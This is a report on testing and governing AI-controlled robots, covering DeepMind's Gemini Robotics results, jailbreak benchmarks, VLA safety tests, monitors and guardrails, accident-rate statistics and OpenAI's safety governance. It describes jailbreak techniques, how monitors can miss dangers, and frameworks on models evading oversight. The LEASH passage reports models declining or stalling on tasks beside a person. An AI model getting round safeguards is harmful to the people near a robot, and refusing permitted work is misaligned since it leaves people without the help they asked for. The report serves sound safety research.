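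The announcement also reports a test of finding the moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The model was 91.3 per cent accurate, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. A robot that pours coffee for an extra second can easily overfill a cup. The 0.96 seconds measures how far the chosen moment is from the right one, not how fast the model replies, although Google presents it as the kind of sub-second performance that safe operation requires.

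Google DeepMind is more cautious in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which was written about the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5. It says the models are designed to stop work when a person enters their operating area, but that "this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". This means DeepMind does not promise a known, very low failure rate for the feature, as the maker of a certified protective stop would. The page also says that DeepMind has not tested the models on every make of robot and that users are responsible for safe use.

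Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids safety-critical uses, including any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Relying on the model to stop a heavy humanoid beside a person would very likely fit that description. The card mentions "significant gains" on safety benchmarks but gives no scores, and refers readers to the announcement and a separate technical report.

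These statements are compatible with the test results, because a model can halt a humanoid in a demonstration, and do so more often than its rivals, without being reliable enough to be the robot's only protection. DeepMind reports all of these results about its own product, mostly on benchmarks it designed, so an outside test would be more convincing evidence that ER 2 is better than its rivals.

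### What Gemini Robotics 2.5 added

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced DeepMind's next VLA on 10 November and presented it as safer, more dexterous and more reliable. *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a Belarusian news report from kv.by, relays Google's claim that real-time reasoning raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely by 33 per cent near obstacles and 43 per cent near people.

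Those percentages are hard to interpret without the original success rates. If the robot had previously completed half of its tasks near people safely, a relative rise of 43 per cent would bring it to about 72 per cent, while a rise of 43 percentage points would bring it to 93 per cent. In the first case, more than one task in four would still end unsafely or unfinished.

DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a public set of prompts that try to trick a robot into doing something dangerous. A jailbreak is a request disguised so that the model carries out what it would otherwise refuse. For example, a user might describe a dangerous action as part of a film scene. The reports of the results disagree:

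| Report | With Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini Robotics ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| kv.by | 99.5% resisted | 82% resisted |
| UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, relaying Ars Technica | 98.8% safe | 73.5% safe |

The two reports may use different measures or different parts of the test, but neither explains the difference. Both show a large improvement. UA.News says the set contained 1,500 prompts, so on its figures about 18 would still have worked with Argon, compared with nearly 400 with ER 2.

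The improvement is probably real, but Google measured it itself. Argon is Google's large general-purpose model, which helped to train Gemini Robotics 2.5 and generated simulations for it. A high score for Argon does not show that the VLA would refuse the same request if someone sent it directly. Resistance to jailbreaks is also only one part of semantic safety. For example, the person with the metal bowl is not trying to trick anyone, and a filter would find nothing suspicious in the request.

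### Tests of VLAs and of robots near people

*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) uses simulation to examine what happens inside the VLA, which tests of planners do not show. It introduces a formal language for describing dangerous scenes, and a program can use these descriptions to generate many versions with different objects, positions and movements. The scenes range from a cluttered but motionless table to work around moving people. The paper tests eight VLAs for physical safety and, separately, two embodied foundation models for semantic reasoning.

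Generating the scenes with a program makes it harder for a model to pass by memorising a layout. *LIBERO-Safety* also describes a tension between generalisation and safety. A plausible reason is that a model good at continuing a task in unfamiliar scenes will also continue in scenes where it should stop.

The results are less encouraging when a real person is within reach of a real robot. *LEASH* (2026) tests general models that control robot arms through agent software. In one task the robot had to move a cleaver around a person's hand, and in another it had to hand someone a small knife. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either task safely.

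In many of these failures, the model did too little. In two trials of the cleaver task that used the researchers' own safety software, it lifted the arm and then declined to continue. In many of the others, it never began the required movement. A robot that leaves the cleaver alone would get a perfect score on a benchmark that counts only harmful actions, even though it does little to help a cook. A fair score therefore has to include both harm and useful work.

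The same research found that Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined comparable tasks in simulation. *LEASH* calls this difference the "Human-Presence Gap". The models' caution around a real person also seems to conflict with Robocurve's hazardous-task test, in which Astra rarely held back with real robot arms, although the target in the best-known case was a doll. The models may become more cautious when the images show a real hand, or the physical tasks may have been harder to begin. Either way, a model's willingness to do something dangerous in simulation is a poor guide to what it will do beside a person. It is reassuring that the models were more cautious around a person here, but there is no guarantee that they always will be.

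### Training a model to avoid harm

The retraining with 200 images is one way to make the model itself safer. *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?* (2026) mentions others for VLAs. SafeVLA uses constrained reinforcement learning, and CoFreeVLA adds an explicit estimate of collision risk, which the robot can use to correct its movement.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and the training procedure adjusts it to earn more reward. In the constrained form, each unsafe event also has a cost, and training looks for the behaviour with the highest expected reward *R* whose expected cost *C* stays within a limit *d*:

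maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*

A common method scores unsafe behaviour and subtracts a multiple of that score from the reward. If the score exceeds a set limit, the procedure increases the multiple, so that unsafe behaviour reduces the reward more. If the score is well below the limit, the multiple can fall, which gives the model more freedom to do its job. Developers therefore don't have to guess in advance how many spilled cups are worth one completed task.

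The limit applies to an average over the practice scenes, so a model can satisfy it and still fail every time in a rare scene. The model can also learn to avoid only events that someone has assigned a penalty. If the simulator has no microwave fires, training gives the model no reason to avoid them. Training on constraints therefore reduces the number of dangerous actions that other protections have to catch, but it cannot show that none remain.

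### Monitors and guardrails

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests language models that direct a humanoid, while a separate program monitors the robot and records whether the models obey five safety rules. The model has to stop the robot if the camera turns off, slow down when a person is close, stop when the person is closer still, shut down on a low battery and stay inside its workspace. Each rule includes a specific number. For example, if someone is less than a metre away, the robot may use at most 30 per cent of its maximum speed.

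The researchers state the rules only once, at the beginning, so the test can show whether a model that obeys at first stops doing so as its session fills with other instructions and images. The monitor does not have this problem, because it applies the same written rule at every step.

Some monitors start from requirements written in ordinary language. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes SAFE-SMART, which converts such a requirement into signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measurements change over time. "Slow down near people" might become "whenever the distance is below one metre, the speed is below 30 per cent within 0.2 seconds". A program can then check a recording of the robot's movement for moments when the statement was false. The translation is the difficult step, because a requirement such as "don't start a fire" has no obvious corresponding measurement.

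Another detector in the survey, SAFE, uses the VLA's internal activity to predict when a movement is about to fail. Its researchers measure how many failures it catches, how often it raises a false alarm and how early it warns. Timing matters as much as accuracy, because a correct warning that arrives 50 milliseconds before a glass hits the floor is too late to help.

A guardrail can also block or change an action. In the microwave example, a robot with several guardrails might work as follows:

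1. The planner proposes to call the VLA with the instruction "put the bowl in the microwave".
2. A guardrail above the VLA checks the bowl's material and the purpose of the step. If the bowl is metal, it blocks the call, and if the material is unclear, it makes the planner ask the user.
3. Once a call is approved, the VLA produces a short series of movements.
4. A second guardrail compares each movement with limits on speed, force and distance, and changes or blocks any movement that would break them.
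5. A protective stop, independent of all these models, halts the robot safely if someone comes too close or the software stops responding.

Engineers can add guardrails to an existing model without retraining it, so a robot maker can add its own protection to a model it licenses from another company. *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?* mentions AEGIS, a safety layer that plugs into a finished VLA. The safety software in *LEASH* combines a written safety policy with three gates and is meant to work with most programs that connect models to robots.

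Guardrails are weaker when each approved action is long. *LEASH* notes that long skills, such as those a VLA carries out after a single call, make a robot faster but harder to supervise. If a guardrail approves "clear the table" when the table holds only plates, and the user puts down a lit candle ten seconds later, the guardrail will miss the candle unless it checks the scene again.

### Whether a better-aligned model is enough

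Researchers disagree about how much of this protection should be inside the model. Some think better models will largely solve the problem. Jindal and colleagues suggest that closing the gaps they found will let AI systems meet functional safety standards such as ISO 13849-1. *LEASH* instead argues that a robot will always need checks outside the model, and asks developers to "treat safety as a core part of the robotic harness", the software that connects the model to the robot.

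The case for relying on the model is that dangers like the metal bowl depend on context. To recognise them, a guardrail needs much the same knowledge of materials, appliances and people's intentions as the planner. A fixed list of rules would miss most of the strange accidents in the hospital reports and block harmless actions, such as putting the metal bowl away. The jailbreak results also suggest that models are improving quickly. A model that understands why an action is dangerous can offer a safe alternative, such as pouring the soup into another bowl.

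The case for outside checks starts with failure rates. If a robot receives one dangerous instruction in every eight hours of work and its model fails to recognise 1 per cent of them, it will carry out a dangerous instruction about once in 800 hours. A safety function at performance level d is allowed to fail dangerously at most about once in a million hours. The comparison is loose, because that standard rates failures of the safety function and not every error of judgement, but the difference is a factor of 1,250, too large to close by scoring a few points higher on a benchmark.

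A guardrail helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the model. If it independently misses one in twenty of the dangerous actions that the model lets through, the robot carries one out about every 16,000 hours. If it misses half of them because it was trained on similar data and receives the same blurred image, the robot carries one out about every 1,600 hours. A second copy of the planner, used as a judge, is therefore likely to protect poorly. A guardrail with a different model and its own sensors should do better, though it will cost more.

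False alarms are the main argument against adding many checks. If a planner makes about one decision a second and one in a thousand is wrongly blocked, the guardrail will interrupt the robot about 29 times in an eight-hour shift. Users may then switch it off. A guardrail for semantic dangers should therefore usually make the robot ask a question or put the object somewhere safe, instead of stopping it completely.

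*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* suggests a sensible division between the two approaches. It treats its five fixed rules as a minimum and gives rules that depend on context as the main reason for involving a language model in safety. A simple program can enforce a speed limit near people more reliably than any language model, so there is little reason to leave that limit to the planner. But the robot needs a model with good judgement to recognise that the bowl is metal and the user wants hot soup, which a simple program cannot do. Preferably, it should also have a second model, trained separately, that can veto the first but cannot move the robot itself.

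## How much testing a general-purpose robot needs

Before a company puts a robot among people, it has to estimate how often the whole machine will hurt someone. This is hard for a robot meant to do any task in any place. Suppose a household robot has 50 tasks and handles 200 kinds of object in 100 different rooms, under 10 kinds of lighting, with people in any of 20 positions. That makes 200 million combinations, without counting stairs, pets or wet floors. At one minute each, 100 robots working 20 hours a day would need about four and a half years to try every combination once. One try per combination would reveal little about a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts.

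Developers therefore make a narrower claim about where the robot is safe, and support it with several kinds of test.

### A stated operating domain

An operating domain is a written description of the tasks, places, loads and people for which the developer claims the robot is safe. The operating domain for a factory job can be very small. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, in which the Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets out of bins and put them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. Testers can list every bracket, bin and tray at such a station, but not everything that "tidy the kitchen" might involve.

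A video of a robot doing many different jobs is weak evidence that it can handle a wide range of tasks, because it may have been trained for each job shown. According to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, Google DeepMind had trained the model specifically for every task in its launch video. DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for the version that runs on the robot, states that the model has limited ability to handle tasks unlike those it was trained on.

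The domain also has to match actual conditions. A factory can use fences and trained staff to keep conditions within the domain. In a home, a toddler can walk into a kitchen that the developer assumed would contain only adults. The robot then has to detect that it is outside its domain and respond safely, and this ability also needs testing.

### Simulation

Most tests of the learned model can take place in simulation, where they are fast and nobody gets hurt. The software in *vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) completes 2,000 simulated attempts in about 18 minutes by running 50 copies of the simulator at once, compared with about 14 hours when the attempts run one after another. Testers can put a simulated child in the robot's path thousands of times. They can also build simulations from real scenes, as DeepMind did when it used Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulations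 from a single scene.

Simulators only approximate friction, soft materials, sensor errors and human behaviour, so a robot may pass or fail a simulated test for reasons that don't apply in a real kitchen. When Google DeepMind tested how well its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, could direct a vision-language-action model (VLA), the planner scored 60.0 per cent with a real robot and 42.9 per cent in simulation. The tasks may have differed, so the 17-point difference doesn't precisely measure the effect of simulation, but a developer can't assume that the two rates will be the same.

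The way testers connect a model to the simulator can matter even more. Choi and colleagues found that giving one VLA the wrong source of data on the robot's posture cut its success rate from 97.8 to 42 per cent. Confusing a movement command with a target position gave a success rate of 0 per cent, because the errors accumulated and the robot drifted away from its task. With the right settings, they could reproduce most published scores. They also collected published results for more than 509 models, 81 per cent of which had results on only one benchmark. Their software records the full configuration with each result, which should make configuration mistakes easier to find, but so far it measures only task success, not safety.

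Simulation is good for finding faults and comparing versions of a model, but an hour in a simulator is weaker evidence of a low accident rate than an hour in a real building. Developers can check how far to trust a simulator by running a few hundred of its scenes on a real robot and comparing which ones fail in each.

### Tests on the hardware

OpenAI's job posting for a robotics firmware engineer lists unit, hardware-in-the-loop, integration, stress and failure-injection tests. Unit tests check one piece of software on its own, integration tests check several parts together, and stress tests push the system to its limits, for example with heat or heavy loads.

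In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the robot's real control computer runs while a simulator supplies the sensor readings and calculates the effect of each motor command. Engineers can find out whether the computer falls behind when every camera is active, without risking a 60 kg machine falling over. The test can't reveal a worn gear or show where the real robot would land.

Failure injection is especially important for humanoids because the robot's response to a fault may be the main danger, as it was when Digit lost contact with its safety controller and fell. If engineers list 40 faults and try each at 50 moments, such as mid-step or while the robot is lifting a box, they need 2,000 tests, which is feasible with the robot hanging from a harness. Testing every pair of those faults at the same 50 moments would take 39,000 tests, so engineers have to choose the most plausible pairs. These tests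 show what the robot does after a fault, but not how often the fault will occur, and they leave out faults that nobody thought of.

### Supervised trials and staged release

In a supervised trial, the robot does real work while a trained person stands ready to stop it. This is probably the best way to find situations the developer failed to imagine. However, it makes the robot look safer than it is, because the supervisor prevents some accidents.

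Suppose a robot works for 10,000 hours with no injuries, and its supervisors step in 40 times. If four of those situations would have ended in an injury, the robot on its own would hurt someone about once every 2,500 hours. The injury record alone would not show this. Companies should therefore count interventions as well as injuries and estimate what would have happened without each intervention, perhaps by replaying the situation in simulation. These estimates will often be uncertain. Supervisors also step in when they don't need to, and their attention may drift after weeks without an incident.

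People can also improve a robot's measured performance without anyone recording an intervention. In DeepMind's tests, ER 2 scored 74.0 per cent when it directed a human teleoperator, 14 points more than when it directed a VLA on a real robot. This is probably because a person can recover from a bad grasp or fill in details the instruction left out.

After supervised trials, a developer can release a few robots for a narrow domain, then add more robots, tasks and places as evidence accumulates. DeepMind's early-access programme for its vision-language-action models, which has more than 100 trusted testers according to The Next Web, is an early stage of such a release. Restricting access to a model limits how many people a mistake can affect, but the company still has to decide how many robots may use the model and where.

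### How many hours without an accident

A period without accidents puts an upper limit on how dangerous a robot is likely to be. If harmful events happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of having none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*

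To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot causes fewer than one harmful event per 100,000 hours, a company needs 300,000 hours of operation without one. A fleet of 100 robots working 20 hours a day collects 2,000 hours daily, so this would take 150 days.

| Rate the company wants to rule out | Clean hours needed | Time for 100 robots at 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 15 days |
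| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 150 days |
| 1 per 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 | 1,500 days |

The last line applies the limit for a single protective function at performance level d to the whole robot, which requires more than four years of testing.

If one harmful event occurs during the test, the bound rises to about 4.74/*n*, and the 150-day test has to run for 237 days. A robot therefore has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. Even a robot with a true rate of one event per 300,000 hours, a third of the target rate of one per 100,000 hours, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one event in the first 300,000 hours.

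The calculation assumes that the failure rate, the robot and the conditions stay the same. But parts wear out, and each robot in the 150-day test works for only 3,000 hours, so the test cannot reveal gearbox failures that begin after 5,000 hours. Testers also have to agree in advance on what counts as a harmful event and notice every one that occurs.

The test conditions have to resemble the robot's later use, especially in how often people are nearby. If someone is within the robot's reach for 5 per cent of the test, the 300,000 hours include only 15,000 in which it could have hit anyone. For those hours, the upper bound is one event per 5,000 hours. A company could therefore pass the test in a nearly empty warehouse and have very little evidence about how safe the robot would be in a family kitchen.

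The same formula helps in planning a staged release. After 10,000 clean hours, the upper bound is still an average of three harmful events in the next 10,000 hours. To keep that figure to 0.3, a company could add only 1,000 hours before reviewing the evidence again. If it relied on statistics alone, it would have to expand very slowly, so early releases also need other protections, such as barriers, low speeds or light arms.

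### When the model changes

Developers often update learned models, and each update produces a new checkpoint, a fixed version of the trained network. Retraining can change the network's behaviour even in scenes the developer did not intend to affect. The company therefore can't simply count the old checkpoint's failure-free hours as evidence about the new one.

DeepMind's ER 1.6 planner scored 47.2 per cent on a test of following safety instructions, and its ER 2 planner scored 97.9 per cent. An improvement that large makes results from one version a poor guide to the next, and other behaviour could get worse without anyone measuring it.

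A robot maker that uses a model on someone else's servers may not be able to keep the version it tested. DeepMind released ER 1.6 in April 2026, and Google scheduled its shutdown for 31 August, so the model was due to be available for about as long as the 150-day test. A developer with an in-house programme can keep an old checkpoint running for as long as it wants. But if it updates its robots every month, a fleet of 100 collects only 60,000 hours per checkpoint, which is enough to rule out a rate of one harmful event per 20,000 hours but not a lower rate.

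Regression tests reduce the problem. Before release, the developer runs each new checkpoint through a fixed set of scenes, including every past failure. Simulation makes this practical for every update. The tests are good at catching old faults that return, but may miss new ones. Each scene also needs repeated runs, because the 3/*n* rule applies to attempts too. If a checkpoint passes a scene 50 times out of 50, its failure rate there could still be nearly 6 per cent.

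A separate protective layer on the robot can save more testing if it checks speed and distance and stays the same when the model changes. The robot then hits someone only if the model commands a dangerous movement and the layer misses it. If the model commands one dangerous movement every 100 hours and the layer misses one in 10,000 of them, the robot hits someone about once every million hours.

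Engineers can test that layer by deliberately sending dangerous commands, with a dummy in the robot's path. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a miss, or 500 hours at one trial a minute. After each model update, they only need to remeasure how often the new checkpoint issues dangerous commands. That takes hundreds of hours, compared with three million to establish the same claim by testing the whole robot.

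This multiplication is valid only if the layer catches about the same share of dangerous commands from the new model as from the old one. It might catch fewer if the new model reaches behind the robot, where the sensors have poor coverage and the engineers ran few trials. The layer also would not stop the robot from putting a metal bowl in a microwave. The method could therefore save a lot of collision testing, but developers still have to test each new checkpoint for dangers that depend on what objects are and how they are used.

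### Current success rates

DeepMind published unusually detailed results for Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, but humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* notes that the announcement contained no independent test results.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
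| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Ziplock bag task | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Dustpan task | 32% |
| Franka Duo arms with a two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The humanoid failed nearly one time in three when picking things up from a table, and more than half the time when picking them up from the floor. The same checkpoint controlled all three set-ups, but its results varied widely even among the five tasks done with the SharpaWave hands. Unscrewing a bulb, for example, is probably easier than screwing one in because the robot doesn't have to line up the thread first. The average for those five tasks, about 49 per cent, does not show this difference.

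DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5, the November 2026 version, on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory. It reported success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than before, depending on the task, and robots that worked 20 to 30 per cent faster. These gains are relative, so any task whose success rate doubled must have started at 50 per cent or below.

The success rate in the Mercedes-Benz pilot was 96 per cent. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran. Without the number of attempts, readers cannot tell how precise the 96 per cent figure is. With 24 successes in 25 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 80 to nearly 100 per cent. With 960 in 1,000, it would run from about 95 to 97 per cent.

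The pilot's 96 per cent is hard to compare with the earlier 45.7 per cent for picking things up from the floor. Sorting brackets is one narrow job, and Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models had improved greatly during a few weeks of extra training. According to UA.News, Carolina Parada of DeepMind said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many kinds of task. Her colleague Kanishka Rao expects the remaining 4 per cent to be hard to eliminate. At one bracket a minute, a 4 per cent failure rate would mean about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift.

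### Why a successful task can still be unsafe

Those 19 failures might all be harmless. A robot that closes its hand on empty air has failed its task without endangering anyone. A robot can also push someone's arm out of the way, put a cup on the right shelf, and pass a test of task success. Success rates are measured per attempt rather than per hour, as the accident rates above are. A company therefore can't use a robot's success rate to calculate how often the robot will hurt people.

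Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, measured safety separately by monitoring everything a simulated robot did on the way to its goal. Their rules describe the order in which things may happen. One says that whenever the robot has grasped an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot releases it:

always (grasped → (stable grasp until released))

At each moment, a program checks, for example, whether the robot's hand is holding the object and whether the object is slipping. If the object slips, the program records a violation, even if the robot recovers and finishes the job. It resumes checking once the robot returns to a safe state, so it can count several violations in one run. Other rules forbid touching a clean bowl after touching raw food without washing in between, or letting go of an object before it is fully inside a cabinet.

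A robot that does very little breaks few rules, so Huang and colleagues divide the number of violations by the number of triggers, which are the occasions when a rule became relevant. Each new grasp is a trigger for the grasping rule.

Researchers tested seven robot models on a total of 90 simulated tasks, and each model made 50 attempts at each task it was tested on. Successful attempts still broke safety rules, though failed attempts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per trigger. In the kitchen simulator, the rate was about 0.03 violations per trigger on short tasks and 0.075 on long ones. For a task with 20 triggers, each carrying the same independent risk, the chance of at least one violation would be about 46 per cent at the lower rate and 79 per cent at the higher one.

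When the robots plated or served food, the rate was higher in successful attempts (about 0.10) than across all attempts (about 0.06). Huang and colleagues conclude that some robots succeeded through unsafe contact. A developer that selected models only for success on such tasks might therefore also select for unsafe behaviour.

On the simpler tabletop tasks, models with higher success rates were also safer. In the kitchen simulator, the more successful models tended to have more violations per trigger, but that comparison included only five models and was not statistically significant. The kitchen result is weak evidence that better models are more dangerous, but it gives developers good reason to measure safety separately from success.

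A violation in these tests may be only a brief knock against a cupboard, so 0.03 violations per trigger is not an injury rate. The monitor also reads the exact position of every object from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to estimate positions with imperfect sensors. Even so, developers could use a similar monitor in supervised trials, where unstable grasps and unwanted contacts would be far more common than injuries and would reveal problems much sooner.

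## Who decides inside the company

If a humanoid drops one box in fifty near a worker during a supervised trial, someone at the company has to decide whether to redesign the gripper, keep people further away or carry on, and someone else may want the robot on site within days. OpenAI has published a fair amount about how it makes such decisions for software models, but the main public evidence of how it makes them for robots is a pair of job postings.

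### What the job postings describe

In October 2026, OpenAI was advertising for a Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics, at a salary of $381,000 to $423,000, to lead the product safety strategy for its robots. The engineer will write hazard analyses, set safety requirements for the designers, plan the evidence for future certification and represent the company to regulators and standards bodies.

The posting names two methods of finding hazards. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a method from the car industry, engineers start with a harmful event, such as the robot falling on someone. They grade how bad the injury would be, how often people are in that situation and whether they could get out of the way. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start with the parts and list the ways each can fail. They commonly score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood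 and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A knee sensor that reports the wrong angle might get 9 × 3 × 4 = 108. Adding a second sensor that exposes the error could lower the detection score from 4 to 2 and the total to 54. It matters who has the final say on these scores because they are judgements, and a manager with a deadline could also bring the total down to 54 by deciding that the fault was already easy to detect.

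The engineer will also write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a humanoid that carries cable on a closed building site, the argument might run as follows:

- Workers normally stay beyond the distance the robot could reach if it fell, and the site plan and barriers are the evidence.
- If someone comes closer, the robot slows down and lowers itself, as trials with a moving dummy have shown.
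- The robot can still lower itself after any likely single fault, according to the failure-injection tests.
- The model does not send the robot outside its area, according to tests of the current checkpoint.

A critic can challenge each line separately. The last line also stops being valid whenever the company installs a new checkpoint, so someone has to keep the case up to date and be able to say when it no longer holds.

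The safety engineer's powers at that point are less clear. OpenAI is looking for someone who enjoys "influencing engineering decisions without direct authority". Job advertisements often use this phrase, and here it appears in a list of personal qualities, so it isn't a formal statement of the engineer's powers. But the rest of the posting is consistent with it. The engineer makes recommendations that balance technical, regulatory, operational and business considerations, and the posting mentions no power to halt a test or a release.

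The standards that OpenAI lists for this job, such as ISO 10218 and ISO 13849, are mostly for industrial machinery. The list doesn't include ISO 13482, which would apply to home robots, although it ends with "comparable safety standards". The industrial focus fits the company's plan to start with robots that help build its infrastructure.

The firmware engineer has more direct control over safety, because this person designs the mechanisms that detect faults and put the robot in a safe state. In the job posting for this role, OpenAI asks the engineer to make trade-offs across "performance, memory, power, schedule, and safety". The engineer would therefore help decide how much time to spend on the safety mechanisms they design. That is normal in a small team, but IEC 61508, a functional safety standard that OpenAI names in the other posting, requires an assessor who is independent of the design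 work, and more independence where a failure would be worse. OpenAI also asks the firmware engineer to make heavy use of AI coding tools such as Codex, so an AI model may write some of the code meant to catch another model's mistakes.

These postings are evidence of what OpenAI intended when it wrote them, but not of whether it filled the jobs or whether managers listen to the people in them. The safety lead's tasks include helping to build the safety engineering function as the robotics organisation grows, which suggests that little of that function existed yet.

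### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a procedure for deciding which safeguards a dangerous software model needs. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group has no veto, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

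Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, says the nonprofit behind the company kept total control only over the narrow domain of safety and security, under commitments to the attorneys general. If so, the nonprofit's board could presumably stop a release that the chief executive wanted. The group's examples are all about software, such as how to test a model of unknown capability and how quickly to resume training after an incident.

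OpenAI has shown that it will stop work even when this disrupts its plans. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company had paused two weeks of training meant for deployment and was holding back its largest planned run. Many research jobs related to Astra also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. This is evidence that safety staff can win an argument at OpenAI. But the pauses followed a breach of another company's systems and a possible "critical" rating for cyber capabilities, neither of which would be present if a robot broke a technician's wrist.

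OpenAI appears to have published no comparable procedure for robots, and it became harder to tell who would decide when the November 2026 reorganisation split the researchers, under Mark Chen, from the hardware teams, under Greg Brockman. For example, the safety lead might find that a new checkpoint swings the arms so fast that the robot can no longer kneel in time. Chen's researchers could retrain the model, or Brockman's engineers could fit stronger leg motors, and each group might reasonably think the other should make the change. The first person with authority over both groups is presumably Sam Altman.

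OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly whether anyone holds the safety job, which of the two organisations it now belongs to, or whether that person could delay the demonstration planned for 2027. If the job moved with the hardware staff, the safety lead works in the organisation that brings products to market, which makes it easier to get a design changed early but harder to refuse a launch.

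### Frontier safety frameworks and injuries by robots

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

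A robot injury fails several of the tests for a new category. The harm must be on that enormous scale. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, but industrial robots were crushing people long before then. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. If 10,000 humanoids each hurt someone once in ten years, they would injure about 1,000 people a year, but the company could recall them after the first few dozen injuries. The framework comes closest to covering physical machines in its biology category, where one threshold covers a model that could make a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. A robot could be part of that equipment, but the danger would come from the biological threat it made.

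OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, comes closer. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Its "loss of control" category includes autonomous conduct that would be murder or assault if a person did it. A humanoid that deliberately pushed someone away from its off switch might fit that description, but one that fell on someone after a sensor failed would not, because an accident is not normally an assault.

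OpenAI's tiers for grading loss of control concern long tasks, deception and evading monitors, and the company calls most of them exploratory. Its risk assessment mainly covers models it has deployed externally. The assessment applies to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. A robot working in OpenAI's own data centre would probably count as internal use.

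The other two developers' frameworks also emphasise capabilities. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* set its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Neither had a category for a robot injuring someone, though both companies revise these documents fairly often. OpenAI was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal.

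OpenAI has good reason to leave ordinary injuries out of its framework, because treating a bruised foot and an engineered virus the same way would not work for either. It notes that its other safety measures cover many less severe harms. Google DeepMind handles robot safety separately, through its ASIMOV benchmarks and model cards. The weakness at OpenAI is that its separate process for robots is not public. Outsiders can look up the threshold and the reviewing group for a model that gets better at designing viruses, but not for a humanoid that falls over too often.

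OpenAI's latest statement on the subject, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, does not obviously fill the gap either. It arranges the company's safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse and misalignment once they are on sale. The obvious robotic equivalent of a sandbox is a fenced test area, but physical containment is harder to keep up because a technician has to go inside to replace a robot's broken finger.

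### The embedded assessments

On 16 November 2026, three days after news of the reorganisation, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explain what each organisation will do.

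| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A broader test of the monitors still awaits agreement |
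| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

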